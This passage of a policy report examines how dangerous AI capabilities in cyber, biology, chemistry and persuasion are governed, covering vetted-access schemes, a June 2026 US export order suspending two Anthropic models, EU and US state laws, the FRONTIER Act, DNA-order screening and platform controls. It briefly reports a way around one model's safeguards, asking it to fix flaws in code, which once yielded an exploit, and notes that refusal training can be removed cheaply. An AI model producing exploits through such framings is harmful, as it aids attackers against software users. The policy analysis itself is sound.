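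The best argument for letting the companies decide who gets access is that somebody has to, and they can see how their models are being misused. Anthropic also publishes its criteria, which is better than choosing partners privately. The US government's role in the top level of access involves a public authority, but only one country's, and it does not give rejected applicants an independent hearing. Anthropic lets people reapply after seven days, but neither company's rules mention an outside appeal. An independent reviewer could hear appeals without weakening security, since judging an application does not require access to the model.

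### Stolen and resold access

A vetted account is worth stealing because it has fewer blocks than a public one. The NCSC reported that attackers had reached hosted models through illegal resellers, which shows there is a market for access, although the NCSC did not say the resold accounts were vetted.

To reduce this risk, Anthropic requires members with Defense Access to replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. From 15 December it will stop accepting these keys and require logins that resist phishing. Red Team Access also requires company-controlled devices and background checks. These measures work better against thieves than against an approved employee who sells answers or runs requests for someone else. The main protection against such employees is the record of their requests.

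OpenAI similarly says in the Japanese version of its application form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, that it expects its checks to reduce the risk of misuse when combined with other safeguards, not to prevent all of it. That is a reasonable standard. A provider that closes a stolen account can't take back an exploit the thief has already written.

### How well vetting suits each capability

Vetting suits cybersecurity fairly well because the field has recognised employers and qualifications, and a tester can show written permission from a system's owner. But vetting loses value as open-weight models catch up. By December, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Mythos 5 in tests, so vetting the users of Mythos 5 protects much less than it did in June. Anthropic's decision to let the public search for flaws came soon after GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos 5 at that task, when a block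 would have withheld little from attackers. Providers should keep moving the restriction to their newest models and to the skills that open-weight models still lack, mainly reliable exploit writing.

Vetting is probably most valuable in biology. Few people need help with the dangerous parts of the field, and most of them work for institutions that can vouch for them. Laboratory projects also take weeks or months, which gives a provider time to notice a worrying series of questions, whereas someone can write an exploit overnight. However, credentials do not prove good intentions. The biodefence researcher thought to have sent the 2001 anthrax letters might well have passed these checks. Because one mistaken approval could do permanent harm, biology programmes need both strict admission and close monitoring afterwards.

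Chemistry is harder to judge. Fable's classifiers group it with biology, but chemists work in far more industries than biologists, and neither company seems to run a separate programme for them.

Vetting hardly works for persuasion. Legitimate users of persuasion tools include charities, shopkeepers, politicians and anyone writing to a local newspaper. They share no qualification that a company could check, and an identity document does not show whether someone plans to lie. A company that licensed political persuasion would also be deciding who may campaign with its tools. Fable's classifiers do not cover persuasion, and blocking requests for a convincing argument would stop much ordinary writing. Account monitoring works better because it can detect one customer running 100 false personas without making honest users apply for permission. But a propagandist can avoid it by using an open-weight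 model.

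## Laws on release and controls outside the model

Anthropic and OpenAI largely decide how to vet their users, but a government can overrule them. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch. It could not have forced the withdrawal of a model whose weights were already public. None of the United States, the European Union and China requires a licence to publish weights. Other controls apply at later steps of an attack, such as ordering DNA or opening fake accounts, whichever model the attacker used.

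### The June 2026 export order

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. This included foreigners in the United States, even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

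The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor flaws that were already known, and other public models could find them without any workaround. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, adds that in one case the model also showed how to exploit a flaw.

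On 26 June a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. It did not mention Fable. The department ended the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. By then the department's AI laboratory had tested Fable's new safety filter.

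The order lasted 18 days. It showed that a government can cut off worldwide access to a hosted model within hours, but it also cut off defenders. Project Glasswing's partners lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, although they could still use Anthropic's other models.

### The dispute over its legal basis

Export rules allow the Commerce Department to tell a single company, by letter, that it needs a licence to export something that would not otherwise require one. The department justified this by citing the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a separate regulation covering items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

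The main objection is that using a hosted model may not be an export, because the user receives answers but never the weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress is considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the department power over such access, which suggests that it does not already have that power.

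Foreign developers may be able to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers, which is called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this a weak reason to treat access as handing over the technology. Engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules on disclosure to foreigners inside the United States exclude that version.

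The order's scope was another problem. It covered every foreign person, while the military intelligence rule concerns only particular countries. One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

The government's case has some support. Loveless points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a leading model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a narrower theory, in which a single answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. That theory would fit weapons advice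 fairly well, but the letter restricted the models as a whole and named no such item. The government withdrew the order a week after the lawsuit but did not give up its claim that it could issue another.

### Why export rules fit published weights badly

Sharing a model's weights fits the legal idea of an export better than providing hosted access does, because anyone who receives the weights has the technology itself. But the export regulations exempt software already widely available to the public. A Biden administration rule issued in January 2025 controlled the weights of some closed models but, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes, excluded any weights that developers had published. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

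Licensing works by stopping a known exporter at the moment of transfer, so it is also hard to apply once thousands of people hold the files and no single exporter remains. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work, but only if they are applied at the right points. For an American developer's model, that would mean applying them before publication.

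American export law constrains Z.AI and Moonshot even less, because they publish from China. In January 2025 the US government put Z.AI, then called Zhipu AI, on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed firms, but the company has continued to publish weights. The government also considered allowing US companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Such a rule could discourage American businesses from using the models, but it would have little effect on criminals who had downloaded them.

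The June order therefore restricted the models that were easiest to monitor and correct. By November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as Mythos 5 in the UK's hacking tests.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the most demanding law now in force on general-purpose models. It exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

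A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the EU rules. It names four risks that developers should assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The rules therefore cover all three capabilities in this report, which is unusual. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code puts more weight on safeguards and documentation before release because open-weight models are hard to monitor afterwards.

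The Act does not require developers to get permission before publishing a model. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous model, but a recall would not remove private copies. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so people who do it would not normally take on those duties.

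The computing threshold can miss capable models as well. A common estimate of training computation multiplies six by the number of parameters active for each token and by the number of tokens. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from late 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the EU threshold and about a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ threshold in American laws. The Commission can designate a smaller model because of its abilities, but it has to notice the model first.

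### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and must publish a report on each new model before or when they release it.

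| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and its definition does not include influencing an election.

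Neither law forbids publishing the weights of a dangerous model. The New York legislature first passed a version that barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but dropped the ban when it brought the law closer to California's. A company could now disclose a serious biological risk and publish the weights anyway, if its own plan allowed this. The laws do make that choice visible and make it risky to mislead the public about test results.

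### Federal policy in the United States

Federal officials considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided against it. In a report that year, the telecommunications agency NTIA advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. The evidence was very different then. The report's chapter *Public Safety* stated that no model at the time helped with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons more than information already on the internet did. It also cited research showing that removing the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models cost less than $200.

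An executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to submit leading models for government review before release. Just Security reports that officials cut the review period from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30 and added a clause stating that the order created no mandate. The detailed framework followed in August, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found in October that it was still secret. Axios reports that the framework covers closed models and explicitly does not restrict open ones after release.

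Companies may feel less free to refuse than the order suggests. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved organisations at the government's request. Officials cleared a wider launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of export controls has made the voluntary scheme compulsory in practice. The think tank often criticises the administration, but OpenAI also said that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

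Hosted models now face informal pressure that open-weight models mostly escape. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* objects to this difference. It opposes a ban on open models but argues that their developers, like anyone else, should have to reduce foreseeable risks. An article in Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would push users towards Chinese models without slowing China's progress. This argument is weaker against testing requirements than against a ban, because a developer can meet the requirements and still publish.

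### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the main pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, and it went to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a safety report on release and tell the government about serious incidents. Larger companies would also need a risk plan and a yearly outside audit. The largest, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed independent body to assess their safeguards.

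The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification" when the release calls for a new risk assessment. A company that had hosted a model for months would therefore have to report on it again before or when it published the weights. This improves on laws that treat hosting a model and releasing its weights alike.

The bill also disregards the risk from information that people can get in similar form elsewhere, unless the source is another general AI model. A developer therefore could not easily excuse dangerous answers by showing that an older open-weight model gave them too. However, the bill counts help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", and a developer might argue that published models have already made it publicly available.

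The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order on fresh findings. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. No federal body could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way, so the bill would replace letters like the one Anthropic received with a process that a company could challenge. As with an EU recall, an order issued after the weights were published would not recover them.

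The bill has two other weaknesses. It would let officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. It would also stop states from imposing their own duties on the same subjects, overriding much of the California and New York laws. A broader bipartisan draft from June would suspend state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

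A law requiring a licence to publish weights would probably face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

### China

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models. *Beyond the Binary* found that they deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing advanced models for unexpected abilities. Tse and colleagues note that TC260, a national standards body, recommends that open-source developers disclose risks and define prohibited uses. Z.AI delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and presented the delay as its own decision.

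In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the Chinese government was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open weights. Because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, such restrictions could slow the spread of dangerous capabilities more than any American export rule. But they might be meant to protect a national industry, and would not necessarily target the most dangerous capabilities.

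### Proposals for release by tiers

Most existing laws require a developer to assess a model and explain its release decision. Proposals for tiered release would also link the type of access to the result of the assessment.

Tse and colleagues propose sorting models into three zones. In the green zone, a model's risks are broadly acceptable even after someone has removed its safeguards or trained it to cause harm, so the developer may publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages, limits it to vetted researchers, or hosts it while deciding whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, the model has crossed a limit set in advance, and the developer suspends the release.

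*Beyond the Binary* proposes letting approved researchers download some models that are too dangerous to release to everyone, much as medical databases share patient records. Other researchers could work with a model in a protected environment without receiving its weights. Government AI institutes would help set the thresholds. The report says some future models might never be safe to release openly. To show why companies need common thresholds, it notes that in 2025 Anthropic applied extra safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because of possible weapons risks, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general tests.

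Restricted downloads have a serious weakness, because a single leak can make the weights public. If each of 100 approved researchers independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking them in a year, through carelessness or theft, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%. With 1,000 researchers, it would be over 99%. Protected environments are safer because the files never leave them.

Both proposals are voluntary, and neither solves the problem of a competitor with looser standards. Their most useful requirement is that developers set the thresholds before seeing the results, which makes it harder to adjust them to suit a planned launch. Tse and colleagues would also take society's defences into account, so a model too dangerous to publish one year could be acceptable a few years later. How soon that happens depends on controls outside the model.

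### Screening DNA orders

Most people who want a particular stretch of DNA order it from a company. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. If an order looks suspicious, a specialist reviews it and may refuse it or contact the authorities.

In the earlier example of a three-step attack, a model that helped with production raised the attacker's overall chance of success from 2% to 10%. If screening then cut the chance of getting the materials from 50% to 10%, the overall chance would fall back to 2%. Effective screening could therefore cancel the model's entire contribution, even if the attacker ran the model at home without any safeguards.

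Screening of gene synthesis orders has mostly been voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, agree to follow a common procedure and have estimated that they hold about 80% of the world market. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. A May 2025 executive order required officials to replace those rules within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025.

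Screening of DNA orders has considerable gaps. Companies outside the industry group may screen less carefully or not at all, and a company that refuses a customer may have no routine way to warn others. Some laboratories can make DNA on their own machines without placing an order. Screening also does not prevent someone from stealing dangerous material or collecting it from nature.

Tests show that screening often fails in practice, though nobody can count the attackers it has deterred. In a 2024 exercise, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of a historical pandemic virus, and 36 of 38 companies supplied them. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that several screening programs had missed many harmful proteins redesigned by AI. After an update, the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The *Science*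 study tested software on computer-generated sequences, not companies handling real orders, but it shows that developers can improve screening quickly once they know about a weakness.

Laws that required every supplier to screen orders, with regular test orders to check compliance, would address the weakness the MIT exercise exposed. They would have far smaller downsides than withholding every model that is good at biology, and would also protect against misuse of models that are already public.

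Chemical agents need different controls. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds nearly every country and requires governments to declare and control listed chemicals and to accept international inspections. But many starting materials have ordinary industrial uses, so suppliers have to judge customers as well as products. The United States weakened its defences when Congress let a programme for securing high-risk chemical sites lapse in 2023.

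### Faster patching and safer defaults

Software makers can reduce the harm from exploit-writing models by fixing flaws sooner, installing updates automatically and selling products with safe default settings, such as a unique password for each device or a second login step. These measures protect users whether the attacker uses a hosted model, an open-weight model or no model at all.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes much of this compulsory for companies that sell software or connected devices in Europe. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. From December 2027, new products must have secure default settings and receive security updates, normally for at least five years. Unpaid open-source volunteers are exempt, and the organisations that support them have lighter duties. Britain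 has banned shared default passwords on consumer devices since 2024. The United States has relied more on voluntary pledges from manufacturers, though a 2021 directive gave federal agencies deadlines for fixing flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting.

The evidence for these measures is better than for DNA screening:

- The security company Bitsight found in 2024 that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix flaws on the US government's list of exploited ones, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Part of the difference may come from the attention that exploited flaws would attract anyway.
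- A 2023 Microsoft study found that a second login step cut the risk of a break-in by more than 98% for accounts whose passwords had leaked. Exposed passwords are among the weaknesses that AI-assisted attackers used in 2026.
- Google wrote more of Android's new code in programming languages that prevent common memory errors. Such errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024.

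The Android result matters most for new flaws, because attackers can't exploit an error that the programming language prevents, while a second login step is little help against an exploit that bypasses the login. But rewriting old code takes years, and an AI model that finds thousands of flaws creates work for maintainers now. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a draft federal bill would require AI companies to give open-source developers access to models that can find and fix flaws. This would help only if the developers also had time to check the patches, so funding for maintainers may matter as much as access.

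These laws do little to help a hospital whose old equipment no longer receives updates. It would have to replace the equipment or isolate it from the internet, and both cost money.

### Fake accounts and labels of origin

Platforms look for groups of accounts that share devices, payment details or unusual patterns of posting, and remove those falsely presented as belonging to unrelated people. This makes it harder for propagandists to reach an audience, which is their main difficulty. Platforms can do this without knowing which model wrote the messages.

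The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, including risks from fake accounts. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its paid "verified" badges misled users about who was behind an account. The United States has no comparable general duty, and platforms there mostly enforce their own rules.

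The evidence on enforcement is discouraging. Researchers at a NATO-accredited centre in Latvia have repeatedly bought fake likes, comments and followers to test whether the major platforms remove them. In several rounds, most of the purchases were still online four weeks later. Likes are easier to fake than conversations, so these tests do not show how well platforms would catch AI-run personas, but they suggest that enforcement could be better.

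Labels of origin identify AI-generated content, either visibly or through a hidden watermark that software can detect. Since September 2025, China has required both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's data. The EU's AI Act requires developers to mark AI-generated content so that machines can recognise it. California's labelling law covers large providers of image, video and audio generators, but not text generators. From January 2027, it will bar websites from knowingly offering downloadable models that do not add the required marks to their output.

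Labels are a weak defence against open-weight models. A hosted provider can add a watermark to everything its model produces, but Tse and colleagues point out that users of downloaded weights can avoid or remove it. Text is especially hard to watermark because rewriting can destroy the mark.

Even an accurate AI label may not make a message less persuasive. In a 2025 experiment with about 1,600 Americans, Gallegos and colleagues found that people who knew AI had written a policy argument were persuaded about as much as those who did not. The voters in Lin's election experiments also knew they were talking to an AI. Labels may still help people recognise a faked video, because the deception is about where the video came from. For written persuasion, platforms would do better to focus on who controls the accounts.

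### Which controls fit which capability

| Capability | Bottleneck | Law on release | Control outside the model | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised disinformation | Reaching an audience | EU duty to assess manipulation; not covered by the California and New York laws | Removing fake accounts; labels for images, audio and video | Weak enforcement; labels rarely survive on text from open-weight models |
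| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Writing reliable exploits for new flaws | EU duty to test and reduce risks; state reporting laws; voluntary US review of hosted models | Faster patches, automatic updates, safer defaults and programming languages | Old equipment and overworked volunteers |
| Making biological agents | Laboratory work and production | Same as for software flaws | Compulsory screening of DNA orders and customers | Uneven screening; machines that make DNA on site |
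| Making chemical agents | Production and safe handling | Same as for software flaws | Controls on listed chemicals; checks by suppliers | Starting materials with ordinary uses |
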